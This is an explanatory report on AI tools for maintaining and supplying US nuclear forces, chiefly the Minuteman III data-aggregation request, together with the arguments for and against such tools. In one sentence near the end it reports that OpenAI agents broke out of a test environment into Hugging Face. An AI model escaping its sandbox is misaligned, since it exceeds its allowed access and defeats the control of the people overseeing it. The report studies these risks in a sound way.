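# AI in the maintenance and logistics of nuclear forces

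## Ageing nuclear forces and the maintenance work AI is meant to help with

A nuclear weapon system needs work to keep it usable for as long as it is in service, even if it is never fired. This work is called sustainment and includes maintenance, spare parts, engineering, testing and records. Armed services have begun to use or seek artificial intelligence (AI) for some of it, mostly for clerical and technical jobs such as finding the right drawing or estimating when a component will wear out. These jobs differ from the use of AI to warn of attack or to fire weapons. The best documented case is the Minuteman III, the United States' land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

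On 24 July 2026 the US Air Force asked industry about an AI tool for the Minuteman III programme. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment*, the programme keeps its key data in about 60 disconnected systems, from local hard drives to shared networks, and has no central way to govern them. Staff gather the figures by hand, so it takes a lot of work to answer questions such as when a part may need replacing. The Air Force wants an AI agent (a term explained below) that would draw on design drawings, maintenance data and other records and show them in a single interface in near real time. It also wants the tool to reduce manual compilation by a measurable amount, which it would negotiate with the contractor. Breaking Defense mentions no target for how often the tool's answers must be right.

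The first phase would cover only controlled unclassified information (CUI), American government information that is not secret but may not be freely released by agencies. A later phase could include secret data. The notice describes no role for AI in launching or operating the missiles, and officials maintain that those decisions belong to people.

The notice, number FA820727RRFI1, is market research and carries no promise of money or a contract. Its reply date seems to have moved. In about the second week of August, Breaking Defense reported that replies were due that day, but a later summary of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* on a contract-listing site gives 8 October 2026. An extension is the most likely explanation. No formal solicitation appears to have followed under that number or title. The request includes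 a draft statement of work for custom software that a contractor would design, test and install at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. Descriptions of the tool so far cover only what the Air Force hopes it will do.

That hope calls for some caution, because the Air Force says earlier attempts to build a central digital store for Minuteman III data failed "due to a range of challenges". *Minuteman III program embraces digital sustainment tool*, an undated commentary by McCrea, an officer in the programme, described an earlier project with much the same purpose. The firm Sabel Systems was to create a hub called Teamcenter that would consolidate data, handle workflows, show the health of the fleet and hold three-dimensional drawings for maintenance crews. It is unclear whether Teamcenter was one of the failed attempts. McCrea also argued that moving all of Minuteman III into digital form would not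 be worthwhile so late in the missile's life. That judgement assumed the missile was nearing retirement, an assumption that has since weakened.

### The Minuteman III system

The Air Force has to maintain many facilities as well as the missiles themselves. *ICBM Modernization* (2025), a public report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes more than 600 facilities in five states, including 450 silos and 45 underground launch control centres. The Air Force deploys 400 missiles and has kept the other 50 silos empty to comply with New START, an arms treaty with Russia that was due to expire in February 2026. In August 2026, Breaking Defense still reported that the Air Force must keep 400 missiles ready.

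The force is divided equally among three missile wings, at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, Malmstrom in Montana and Minot in North Dakota. Each wing has 150 silos and 15 launch control centres. Two officers staff each control centre around the clock and are in charge of ten silos, which hardened cables connect to the centre. The silos have no crew. Each contains a missile and all the equipment that keeps it on alert, meaning ready for launch at short notice. Maintainers travel to the silo when something needs repair, and the Air Force also does its heavier overhaul work there.

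The first Minuteman IIIs entered service in 1970 with a planned life of ten years, but a series of life-extension programmes has kept the system in use for more than fifty. The records that the Air Force now wants to link have therefore accumulated over decades of successive refits, at three bases and a programme office.

### Why it may serve until 2050

Until recently the Air Force planned to sustain the whole force through 2030, then draw it down and retire the last missiles in 2036. The replacement, Northrop Grumman's LGM-35A Sentinel, was to reach initial capability in 2029. That plan failed because of Sentinel's rising cost. According to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026), the estimate rose from about $77.7 billion towards $160 billion, largely because of the silos and launch centres the programme requires.

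In January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach in the Sentinel programme. Under that law, a programme whose unit cost grows at least 25 percent beyond its original baseline must go through a Pentagon review, and it ends unless the Pentagon certifies that it should continue. The Pentagon certified Sentinel in July 2024, at a revised estimate of $140.9 billion. It also revoked the programme's Milestone B approval, the permission to enter full engineering development granted in 2020, and ordered a restructuring. According to GAO, the Pentagon identified an atrophied ICBM industrial base as one of the root causes of the breach. That weakness presumably affects the old missile as much as the new one, since both need firms able and willing to make unusual parts in small numbers.

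The schedule has moved several times since. In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) promised a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year and initial capability in the early 2030s. The same month, GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) put the first flight in March 2028, about four years late, and warned that software development was going more slowly than expected. By September the first launch from a pad had moved forward to June 2027, and the Pentagon was considering the new development approval for December, according to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*. New cost figures were not ready that month, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. On 2 December, Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*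 reported Northrop Grumman's announcement that the Air Force had approved flight tests for 2027. No report of the Milestone B decision had appeared by then.

An earlier test flight helps Sentinel more than it helps Minuteman III, because construction is the bottleneck. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the old silos but found that many were too decayed or too costly to upgrade, so it now intends to dig 450 new ones. In *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, Hadley (2026) reported in October that up to 120 of them may stand on land the government does not yet own, and that the Air Force had begun a supplementary environmental study. The handover will also be gradual. The last Minuteman III comes off alert only when the 400th Sentinel is ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the GAO findings. The Air Force must therefore run both systems for a long period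 after Sentinel's "initial capability in the early 2030s".

GAO wrote that the Air Force, facing delays to Sentinel, was evaluating options to operate Minuteman III through 2050, 14 years longer than planned, and that the programme office considered this feasible. An Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the date had nothing to do with the delays and came from the programme office's regular reviews of how long the fleet could last. Both statements may well be true, because a routine review could have produced the estimate and the delays could be the reason it is needed. Officials of the same service also argue both that the missile can last until 2050 and that its replacement cannot wait, and each claim is convenient in a different budget discussion.

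Programme officials told GAO's auditors that the Minuteman III missile itself performs well and that they have enough missiles to meet alert requirements to 2050. They were less sure about the equipment that supports it. Stocks of parts are limited and suppliers have left the business, which threatens flight tests in particular because the Air Force must reserve parts for them. Some subsystems would need an overhaul. Officials also acknowledged unknowns in the electrical equipment on the ground, where diodes, resistors and capacitors that a silo depends on continuously could degrade to unacceptable levels. The guidance system needs attention too. In May 2026 the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Minuteman III (MMIII) Guidance Study Data Call* (2026) asked industry how a contractor might extend the guidance system's life through 2050.

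GAO prepared a table of the specific sustainment risks, but the Pentagon classified it, so the public does not know which parts fail, how often, or how fast the failure rate is rising. This limits what outsiders can conclude about the value of any AI tool for this fleet.

GAO's main complaint was that the Air Force had no risk management plan for the transition between the two missiles. Officials described nine separate forums that dealt with risk, each with its own documents, but the auditors found no risk register, which is a list that gives each risk an owner, a probability, an impact and a planned response. The Pentagon agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, including one that the plan should address Minuteman III's sustainment risks, though the Air Force did not describe how it would carry them out. Software that searches records could help fill in a risk register, but it could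 not settle who is responsible for each risk.

### Four kinds of work and the tools for them

This kind of maintenance involves at least four tasks that call for different software, though people who propose AI for it tend to speak of it as one task.

The first task is predicting failures. Predictive maintenance means repairing or replacing a part when data suggest it will soon fail, rather than after it fails or on a set date. Minuteman III staff, for example, spend many hours assessing when parts may need replacement, according to the July request.

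The traditional tool is a statistical failure model, a formula that estimates the probability of future failures from records of past ones. A common form is the Weibull model, in which the share of parts that survive to age *t* is S(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/η)^β]. The number η sets the time scale, and β sets how risk changes with age. When β is below 1, failures come mostly early, from manufacturing faults; when it is 1, age makes no difference; and when it is above 1, parts wear out. An engineer estimates both numbers from the ages at which parts failed and the ages of those still working. In an invented example, a type of capacitor has η = 80 years and β = 3. A new one has about a 0.02 percent chance of failing in its first five years, while one that has already lasted fifty years has about an 8 percent chance of failing in its next five (1 − S(55)/S(50)). Newer machine-learning models replace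 the single formula with patterns drawn from many measurements, such as voltage, temperature or vibration, but they too need examples of failure for training. With either method, the forecast for a sixty-year-old part assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the ages anyone has observed.

The interface that the Air Force described in July is meant for a second task, searching and joining technical records. It depends on data integration, which means linking records held in separate systems so that people can search and compare them together. Much of this is ordinary, tedious database work. The same valve may have one number on a 1968 drawing and another in a stock list, and someone has to establish that the two entries refer to the same object.

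The AI meant to help with this work is the language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes by predicting text. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model gives high probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that comes next in the training text. To answer a question, the model produces a likely next fragment, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. It does not look anything up, so it can produce a plausible tightening torque for a bolt even if the bolt's maintenance manual was not in its training text. Developers therefore usually add a search step, in which separate software finds relevant passages in the records and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then base its answer on those passages, and the user can check the answer against them. Such a system is especially attractive for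 an old archive because it can match a question to a record that describes the same fault in different words.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools or databases so that it can carry out steps as well as answer questions. If a technician asks which silos hold a certain power supply, the model writes a database query, other software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose its next request, until it has enough for an answer or reaches a limit. What an agent can do depends on the connections its developers give it. An agent that can only read the 60 systems could mislead a technician, while one that can also write to them could alter the records that every later technician relies on. The public accounts of the July request do not make clear which kind the Air Force wants. Breaking Defense describes an agent, while the summary of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center notice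 refers more loosely to an AI-powered tool with query, visualisation and "assessment" capabilities. "Assessment" suggests that the tool would judge the condition of parts as well as retrieve documents about them, in which case one product would be attempting two of the four tasks.

A third task is tracking suppliers and obsolete parts. A part is obsolete when its maker no longer produces it or when nobody can buy it to specification any longer. Part of the difficulty is that the Air Force may know which firm sells it a circuit board without knowing who makes the components on the board, or that one of those makers is about to close a production line. One example of a tool for this task is a platform from the company Air, formerly Govini, which says it has supported Minuteman III since 2022. In a statement on a contract announced in July 2026, Air (2026) promised a combined view of the ICBM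 supply chain that would identify present and future gaps. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and they include no measured results.

The fourth task, planning stores and labour, has the least published evidence from nuclear forces. The nearest published example involves conventional Air Force munitions. SlashGear's *5 Ways You Might Not Realize The US Air Force Is Using* describes Automated Master Storage Planning, an application from the firm Virtualitics that takes in the available space and the storage rules and proposes where everything should go. The plan has to satisfy many constraints at once, since some munitions must be kept a certain distance apart and others must be stored together. This task has an advantage over failure prediction because people can check a proposed plan against the rules before moving any munitions, but must wait to find out whether a forecast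 about a capacitor was right.

The need for more maintainers is easier to document than any AI tool to help them. Officials told GAO that a missile maintainer takes about six years to train fully, and they estimated that the peak year of the changeover to Sentinel would require 10 percent more maintainers than they then had. Each crew will work on either Minuteman III or Sentinel, so the Air Force cannot simply move people between them. Staffing was already a concern during an earlier search for a way to sustain Minuteman III and its successors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looking for ICBM Sustenance* reported that the office responsible at the time expected that it might add 50 engineering posts and 35 in management and contracting over five years.

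In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence, reports and other non-statutory documents. Air Force Materiel Command, the parent body of the Nuclear Weapons Center, accordingly published a "Data and Super Intelligence Strategy", as described in ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. In November the Pentagon renamed its central AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). These documents use the term for AI of any capability, including a program that looks up part numbers, whereas most other writing on AI uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any human being.

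The first phase of the Materiel Command plan, which lasts roughly six months, is an inventory of the command's data repositories and AI uses. The command must complete it before starting the next phase. The command is thus still working out what data it holds while its Minuteman III office is asking industry for a tool to search that data.

### Command, control and launch authority

Maintenance software should not cross into nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. This is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. It can include radios. Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the missiles, has been looking at digital high-frequency radio for Sentinel because it would resist jamming and not depend on satellites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Air Force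 explores digital high frequency for Sentinel, planned re-certification decision nears* (2026). The Minuteman III launch control centres and the officers in them are also part of NC3. The centres are old and costly to maintain, with worn parts, so a maintenance database may hold records about installations that a launch order would pass through.

Launch authority is the legal and practical power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the President holds it. The two officers on duty in a launch control centre would carry out such an order but have no authority to give one.

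## The case for using AI in nuclear maintenance and logistics

The case for AI in this work starts from need. No single official or author sets it out in full, but what Air Force commanders, programme offices and outside analysts say fits together into an argument of roughly this form:

1. The United States must keep its present missiles and bombers ready for years to come, because their replacements are not yet in place.
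2. The parts, the firms that make them and the people trained to fit them are running short.
3. Maintenance staff lose many hours gathering records by hand, and software could do some of the gathering.
4. Software that only informs maintainers has no part in a decision to launch.
5. The fair comparison is with the way people do the work now, mistakes included, and not with a perfect system.
6. The Air Force should therefore use AI for this work.

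The claims about need come mainly from the Air Force, and most of the claims about risk come from outside experts. Almost all the evidence that the tools work as promised comes from the firms that sell them.

### Old weapons, scarce parts and slow records

In *FY26 Posture for Department of Defense Nuclear Forces*, General Thomas Bussiere (2025), then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and the missiles, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2025 that the older forces had "no remaining margin", although demand for them had not fallen. A shortage of parts was severely limiting how much the bomber crews could fly. Manufacturers had left the market, repairs took a long time and firms were not bidding for some of the work. Maintainers were stripping parts from some aircraft to keep others flying. The Air Force had also salvaged unused parts from an aircraft that NASA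 was retiring to use on the E-4B, the flying command post that would connect the President to the forces in a crisis.

Bussiere had good reason to stress shortages because he was asking Congress for money, but GAO, which has no such interest, reported similar shortages of parts and suppliers for Minuteman III, and slow training of its maintainers. The arrival of new weapons does not bring quick relief either. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, General Stephen Davis (2026), who led the command by April 2026, described its mission as sustaining the current forces and fielding the next generation at the same time.

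Good information about parts is more valuable when the parts are scarce, although software cannot make more of them. In a hypothetical case, the Air Force has 60 spares of a component that nobody makes any more. Replacing 30 a year on a fixed schedule would use up the stock in two years. If data showed that only 10 of the 30 due each year were close to failure, replacing only those would make the stock last six years. The gain depends on the data being right about the other 20, which stay in service. Early warning about suppliers is valuable too. A programme office that learns a year ahead that a production line will close can buy a last batch or find a substitute. If it learns afterwards, it may have to take parts from equipment it would rather keep intact.

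Reducing the hours that people spend on records is an easier target, most obviously in the Minuteman III office, which has 60 disconnected systems. A tool that only put the right drawing beside the last few inspection reports would save time, and an engineer would still make the judgement. Demica Reeves, the data officer of Air Force Materiel Command, says that AI has uses in everyone's daily job but cannot work without good data, so the command must improve both together, ExecutiveGov reported. If she is right, some of the benefit would come from putting the records in order, which the Air Force could do without AI.

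According to Bussiere, Global Strike Command already uses AI to project trends in the operational status of its forces and to find problem areas. It also combines its own data with wider Air Force data on cloud platforms to inform the commander's assessment of risk. He called the command one of the Air Force's most prolific users of robotic process automation, software that repeats routine clerical steps such as copying figures from one form to another. He gave no figure for the hours that any of this saves, but he said that a much simpler invention, a heated engine cover for the B-52 bombers at Minot, where extreme cold had been causing engine failures, saves an estimated 7,500 maintenance hours a year.

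### Why supporters think the risk is low

The most useful document for outside opinion on the risk is *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) of a one-day workshop it held in Washington that February. FAS is a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs. The workshop brought together 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy.

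One presenter gave logistics and predictive maintenance as examples of uses that should pose little if any danger to stability or to control of the weapons. When the participants went through the places where AI might enter the NC3 network, they broadly agreed that maintenance and force management carried little risk. They thought AI might even improve nuclear surety, the American term for the rules and design features that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control.

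Presenters at the workshop were less worried about AI output that people can validate for themselves and use without time pressure. A technician warned about a power supply can test it before swapping it, while an officer warned of incoming missiles has minutes to respond and no comparable test. Participants concluded more generally that AI helps most where the stakes are low, the measures of success are clear, real data exist and people can oversee the result. Missile maintenance seems to fit that description fairly well, since the Air Force has decades of records and most decisions about parts can wait a day.

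This agreement carries some weight because neither the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) nor its partner in the workshop, the Future of Life Institute, sells maintenance software, and both exist largely to reduce catastrophic risks. But the participants did not examine maintenance for long. The NC3 network contains more than 200 programmes, so they spent most of their time on the riskiest areas, above all AI that would support a decision to use nuclear weapons. Maintenance served mainly as a safe example to contrast with more dangerous uses. FAS also recommended that, before adopting AI, agencies should find out whether an organisational change or a simpler technology would bring similar benefits at less risk. Such a comparison might turn up alternatives like the engine cover at Minot.

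A second FAS meeting, in February 2026, drew more than 60 people and reached a similar conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes a policy option to begin with bounded uses such as maintenance and logistics, where the benefits are clearer and the government can better manage the consequences of failure. The option also calls for barriers to keep such tools from gradually spreading into more sensitive work. FAS offered it for discussion and did not claim that any individual participant endorsed it.

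The most direct defence of AI in this area is Austin Long's essay for the same meeting. Long is a nuclear policy scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Joint Staff, which serves the senior American military leadership. He ranks possible uses of AI from low risk and high benefit to high risk, and puts force management, which includes logistics, maintenance and readiness, near the low-risk end. His main reason is that moving supplies between many distant sites is much the same problem for a missile wing as for a large civilian company, so the military can borrow methods that others have already tried.

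Long also calls the risks "modest or negligible compared to the status quo" and suggests that AI might help prevent errors like those the Air Force made in handling nuclear weapons and components in 2007. According to AIwire's *Air Force Looks to AI to Help Maintain Bombers, ICBMs*, the Air Force created Global Strike Command after two incidents in which people loaded nuclear warheads and vehicle assemblies onto aircraft by mistake. Such failures happened under a manual system, so the absence of AI does not by itself make a system safe.

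Long does not explain how AI would have prevented the events of 2007. An AI system could plausibly compare each order to move a weapon with the record of what its container holds, and raise an alarm when the two disagree. But ordinary stock-control software could do the same, and neither would help if the record was wrong or if a crew skipped the check. The events are therefore a better argument for reliable records than for AI.

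The principle behind Long's comparison is still sound, because rejecting a tool for making mistakes is unreasonable if the people it assists make more. But applying it requires knowing how often the present process goes wrong, and Long gives no figure. The comparison must also account for the mistakes that people catch. If a tool errs in two look-ups out of a hundred and clerks err in three, the tool still leaves more errors uncorrected if colleagues catch two of the clerks' errors and none of the tool's.

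One of his examples also does not fit well with the claim that support work is separate from launch. Besides predictive maintenance, he proposes that AI agents could make sure that cryptographic keys and software receive routine updates. Keys protect military messages, so this task is much closer to command and control than keeping a list of spare parts.

### What the Air Force has bought

Supporters can cite several years of purchases as well as arguments. The longest-running work on Minuteman III is by Air, formerly Govini, which until 2026 partnered with BAE Systems, the main support contractor for the missile force. In September 2025 it announced that the partnership would continue for a fourth year (Govini 2025). The firm's product, Ark, combines government and commercial data about parts and their makers. Engineers and programme managers use it to see which components are at risk and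 to look for alternative parts and suppliers.

In July 2026 the Pentagon awarded Govini a contract of its own, worth $31 million. Air (2026) described it as a competitive award for work at the ICBM programme offices at Hill Air Force Base, to finish by June 2029. The company will keep dealing with obsolete Minuteman III parts and will also help to buy parts for the new Sentinel system on time. Supporters can reasonably read the repeated renewals as a sign that users find the product helpful, but the renewals do not show how much it helps. In 2025 Govini wrote of "proven results" but did not say how many shortages were avoided, days saved or missiles kept on alert.

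Air costs about $10 million a year, far less than the support it is meant to improve. According to ExchangeMonitor's *USAF awards BAE Systems nearly $1.2 billion extension for ICBM support* (2025), BAE's extension runs from early 2025 to July 2027, so the support costs around $480 million a year. A small saving on that would cover the cost of the software.

Breaking Defense could not establish how the purchase would work with the AI tool that the Air Force asked about nine days after Air announced its contract. The supply-chain platform and the search tool for technical records would probably need some of the same data. Under Materiel Command's new strategy, as ExecutiveGov described it, staff should reuse existing tools before they commission custom software, but the Air Force envisaged custom software in its July request.

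The other firm with experience in this field is Virtualitics, of Pasadena, California. It began working with Global Strike Command in about 2019 under a small-business research contract, and in late 2022 the two announced a larger partnership covering bombers and missiles. The company told AIwire that its system would recommend which parts to replace, explain each recommendation in plain language, and take account of supply problems and maintainers' schedules.

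The Nuclear Weapons Center separately chose Virtualitics Predict for Minuteman III at an event where firms pitched ideas to the Air Force. In an undated release, Virtualitics quoted the centre's commander, Major General Anthony Genatempo, who called the work proposed that day "vital to innovation in the nuclear enterprise". He said this when the award was made, before the product had made any predictions for the missile.

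That contract has since ended, according to a SpaceNews report from a conference in February, apparently in 2024, when the company's bomber contract was still running. The report gave no reason and no results. Trial contracts often end on schedule, so the ending is not evidence of failure. But in July 2026 the Minuteman III programme was still spending considerable labour on judging when parts might need replacing. Virtualitics had set out to help with that work, and its tool does not seem to have removed it.

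At the same conference, Kyle Rice, the chief technology officer of Virtualitics' federal business, said that most AI tools the military uses work from structured data, so a user can trace a result back to its causes. Users of generative AI such as ChatGPT, he said, cannot find out how it reached an answer. The agent that the Air Force now wants for its missile records would presumably use generative AI, so any success that Virtualitics had with structured maintenance data would be weak evidence of how well the new tool will work.

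The bombers show why the Air Force wants such help and how a shortage of parts limits its usefulness. According to GAO figures that AIwire cited, the B-2 met its goal for readiness to fly in six of the eleven years from 2011 to 2021, and the B-52 in only three. In 2020 the Air Force also introduced PANDA, a system from the firm C3 that collects data on aircraft parts so that maintainers can replace them before they break. Five years later Bussiere was still describing a worsening supply of bomber parts. His account does not show that the predictions were poor, but even a good prediction is less useful when no replacement part is in stock.

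The most specific claims concern a different task, planning the layout of munitions stores. Virtualitics' application for this, Automated Master Storage Planning, replaces a method in which specialists consulted manuals and drew their plans on graph paper. It is built around a constraint solver, a program that searches for an arrangement satisfying every rule. Virtualitics told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the application had saved more than 50,000 hours of labour, about a year's work for 25 people. The quoted claim does not include the period, the number of bases, or the estimate of the old method used for comparison. The company also told the magazine that the application cuts planning from weeks to minutes. Daigle (2025), in *AI-enabled readiness contract signed by Virtualitics and U.S. Air Force*, relayed the company's announcement of a renewed contract, which gave the reduced planning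 time as seconds rather than minutes.

Even if every figure is right, none concerns nuclear weapons, which Global Strike Command manages separately. In July, Virtualitics (2025) announced another award, for planning how to pack and move the spare-parts kits that support the command's forces when they deploy. That award probably doesn't cover nuclear weapons either. Two months before the announcement, Bussiere had told the Senate that the existing kits did not meet operational demands. Better packing would help only with the part of that shortfall caused by how people load the kits.

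No independent evaluation of Ark, Virtualitics Predict or the storage planner appears to be public. The Air Force may well have assessed them internally. It could not publish every detail about a nuclear weapon's parts, but it could publish simple measures, such as the hours a task took before and after a tool was introduced, or the share of predicted shortages that occurred. Participants with government experience at the 2025 FAS workshop were wary of the sellers in general, remarking that military technology start-ups had high market values but little product to show. Materiel Command now plans to log each of its AI uses in an Air Force registry called CLARA, which would at least give an auditor a list to start from.

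### Submarines and other nuclear states

The US Air Force made all of these purchases. Virtualitics said its Air Force contracts covered two of the three legs of the American nuclear triad, the bombers and the land-based missiles. The Navy operates the third leg, the missile submarines, and we cannot tell from the Air Force's experience whether the Navy or its suppliers use comparable tools, or how successfully. The Navy may have a similar need for them, since submarines also depend on specialised parts from few makers. But its records, suppliers and repair routines are different, so it would need its own results.

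The FAS documents contain more inference about other nuclear states than reports of what they do. Long argues that AI could help the United States, Russia, Britain and France design warheads, because countries with a lot of data on their own weapons benefit most. China has the money and computing power but a smaller record of tests. Something similar should hold for predicting failures, since a country with a long maintenance history has more data to learn from. Long does not apply his argument to predicting failures, and a country that has kept its old records badly would gain less from them than their age suggests.

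Two academic specialists on China also spoke at the 2025 workshop. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, their session covered whether American sensors could find China's mobile missiles, how noisy its submarines are, and how far its armed forces are moving towards what they call intelligent warfare under centralised command. The summary does not mention AI for maintaining Chinese missiles. Participants warned that governments may assume the worst about a rival's use of AI, including that it has connected automated launch to its early-warning systems. This gives supporters another reason to favour openness about maintenance tools, because a public notice describing a search tool for drawings and repair records leaves a rival less to guess at.

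## The case against, and the case for use under conditions

The main objections to AI in nuclear maintenance come from people who study industrial accidents, military AI in general, civil nuclear power or the future of land-based missiles. The best-known critics have not written about this use directly, so applying their objections to a parts database takes some inference. Other analysts would accept AI for support work, but only with tests and limits, and with a named body responsible for both.

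### Accidents in tightly linked systems

The American sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. In it, he sorted hazardous systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine faster than anyone can understand them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

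Maintenance contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Workers had left two valves in the emergency cooling lines shut, and a repair tag hanging from a switch hid one of the lights that would have shown they were closed. Perrow doubted that more safety devices would fix such problems, since each device is one more part that can fail or mislead. He thought that better management was enough for air travel and chemical plants but that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

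Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested the theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). It was a hard test, because no American weapon had ever detonated by accident, but he found a long series of close calls. In June 1980, for example, a feature meant to reveal faults caused a false warning of attack. The missile warning network routinely sent test messages to check that its lines worked. These messages had the same form as an attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A cheap chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos, so command posts saw large and changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews had started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected no missiles.

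The reply comes from the study of high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous, fast-moving work with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Sagan answered that secrecy and loyalty make it hard for a nuclear command to learn from its mistakes. La Porte protested that his group had never claimed such organisations could avoid all accidents.

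Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, is more hopeful. In *On the Precipice*, a report for FAS, Hays (2026) wrote that organisations achieve high reliability by expecting failures and shaping their procedures and cultures accordingly. He cites Perrow's book as the seminal study of this idea, although Perrow argued that such measures could not make the most complex systems safe.

Even Perrow's founding example is open to dispute. According to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), WASH-1400, an American study of reactor risk, had already rated that type of accident among the most probable. Regulators had moved away from the study before the accident because of gaps in its data, including on the ageing of equipment. The operators also lacked the training and information to diagnose what was happening. Better analysis and preparation could therefore have done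 more than Perrow allowed. Other critics, including the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, have complained that nobody can measure complexity or coupling well enough to say in advance which systems the theory covers.

Software for missile upkeep fits only half of Perrow's description. It is loosely coupled, because decisions about parts are seldom urgent, but linking records makes the system more complex. If the software wrongly treats two similar relays as interchangeable, the mistake might stay in one base's spreadsheet when records are separate. When they are linked, it reaches all three missile wings, and crews may fit the wrong relay in many silos before a fault appears.

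Human checking may also help less than it seems to because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If a tool and a technician each miss one error in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one error in 10,000. If the technician comes to trust the tool and stops looking, the rate returns to one in 100.

### Commercial models and safety standards

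*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues against the military use of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, such as language models, that companies adapt to many tasks. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who left OpenAI in 2021, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. The paper covers military AI generally, mostly software that helps to choose targets or supports commanders' decisions, and does not discuss maintenance.

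Their argument starts from how engineers decide whether a system is safe enough. Society first decides how much risk it will tolerate in a particular use. Engineers then build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system stays within that limit in its operating conditions. One common scale is the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), which sets how often a protective function may fail when needed. The middle column below shows the ranges Khlaaf and Myers West give, and the last column converts them into failures per 1,000 uses.

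| Level | Chance of failure at each use | Failures in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The scale shows what a stated limit looks like, although it does not apply directly to a search tool for repair records, which is not a protective function like an automatic shutdown valve. The public accounts of the Air Force's July request include no such limit.

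According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies have replaced this method with general benchmarks and "red-teaming", their term for probing a model for harmful output. Neither tests the specific task the model will be used for. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than testing vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a high score on a science exam would not show that a model can find the current drawing of a Minuteman valve, and even a more capable model would need evidence for that task.

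Supporters such as Austin Long compare AI with the way people work now. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures, so a similar average can hide different dangers. They add that traditional risk analysis made no such comparison because human labour could not replace the systems it studied. That last point is weaker for maintenance records, which people do search by hand. Comparing AI with people is therefore fair in this case, provided the comparison also considers which errors people catch.

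Critics also object on security grounds. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that commercial foundation models give adversaries more ways to attack military systems. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, as saying that such models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

The AI Now Institute came closer to maintenance in its work on civil nuclear power. Westinghouse and other companies have developed generative AI to help draft the documents reactor operators submit when seeking a licence. The institute objects that these documents are only a means of making those responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks, and that even tiny mistakes could have cascading consequences. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* asks the federal government to forbid generative AI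 in such work.

Part of this also applies to missiles. An engineer who compiles a component's history by hand may notice an odd cluster of failures that a finished summary would leave out. But copying figures from 60 systems teaches an engineer much less than writing a safety analysis does, and a drawing that a tool has found is easier to check than an argument it has written.

In 2026 Khlaaf made her case mainly in articles and interviews. Her September article in *Nature* argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. The same month she spoke to Bloomberg about OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. She said ordinary security engineering would have stopped them well short of the company's data. If she is right, established engineering methods can control at least some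 of the risk.

The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, shares her doubts about reliability. It wrote that the most versatile forms of machine learning are not reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. The institute proposed a federally coordinated investment of $1.5 billion over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned models with explicit logical rules. In a parts database, such a rule might prevent the software from calling two components interchangeable unless an engineer had approved the substitution.

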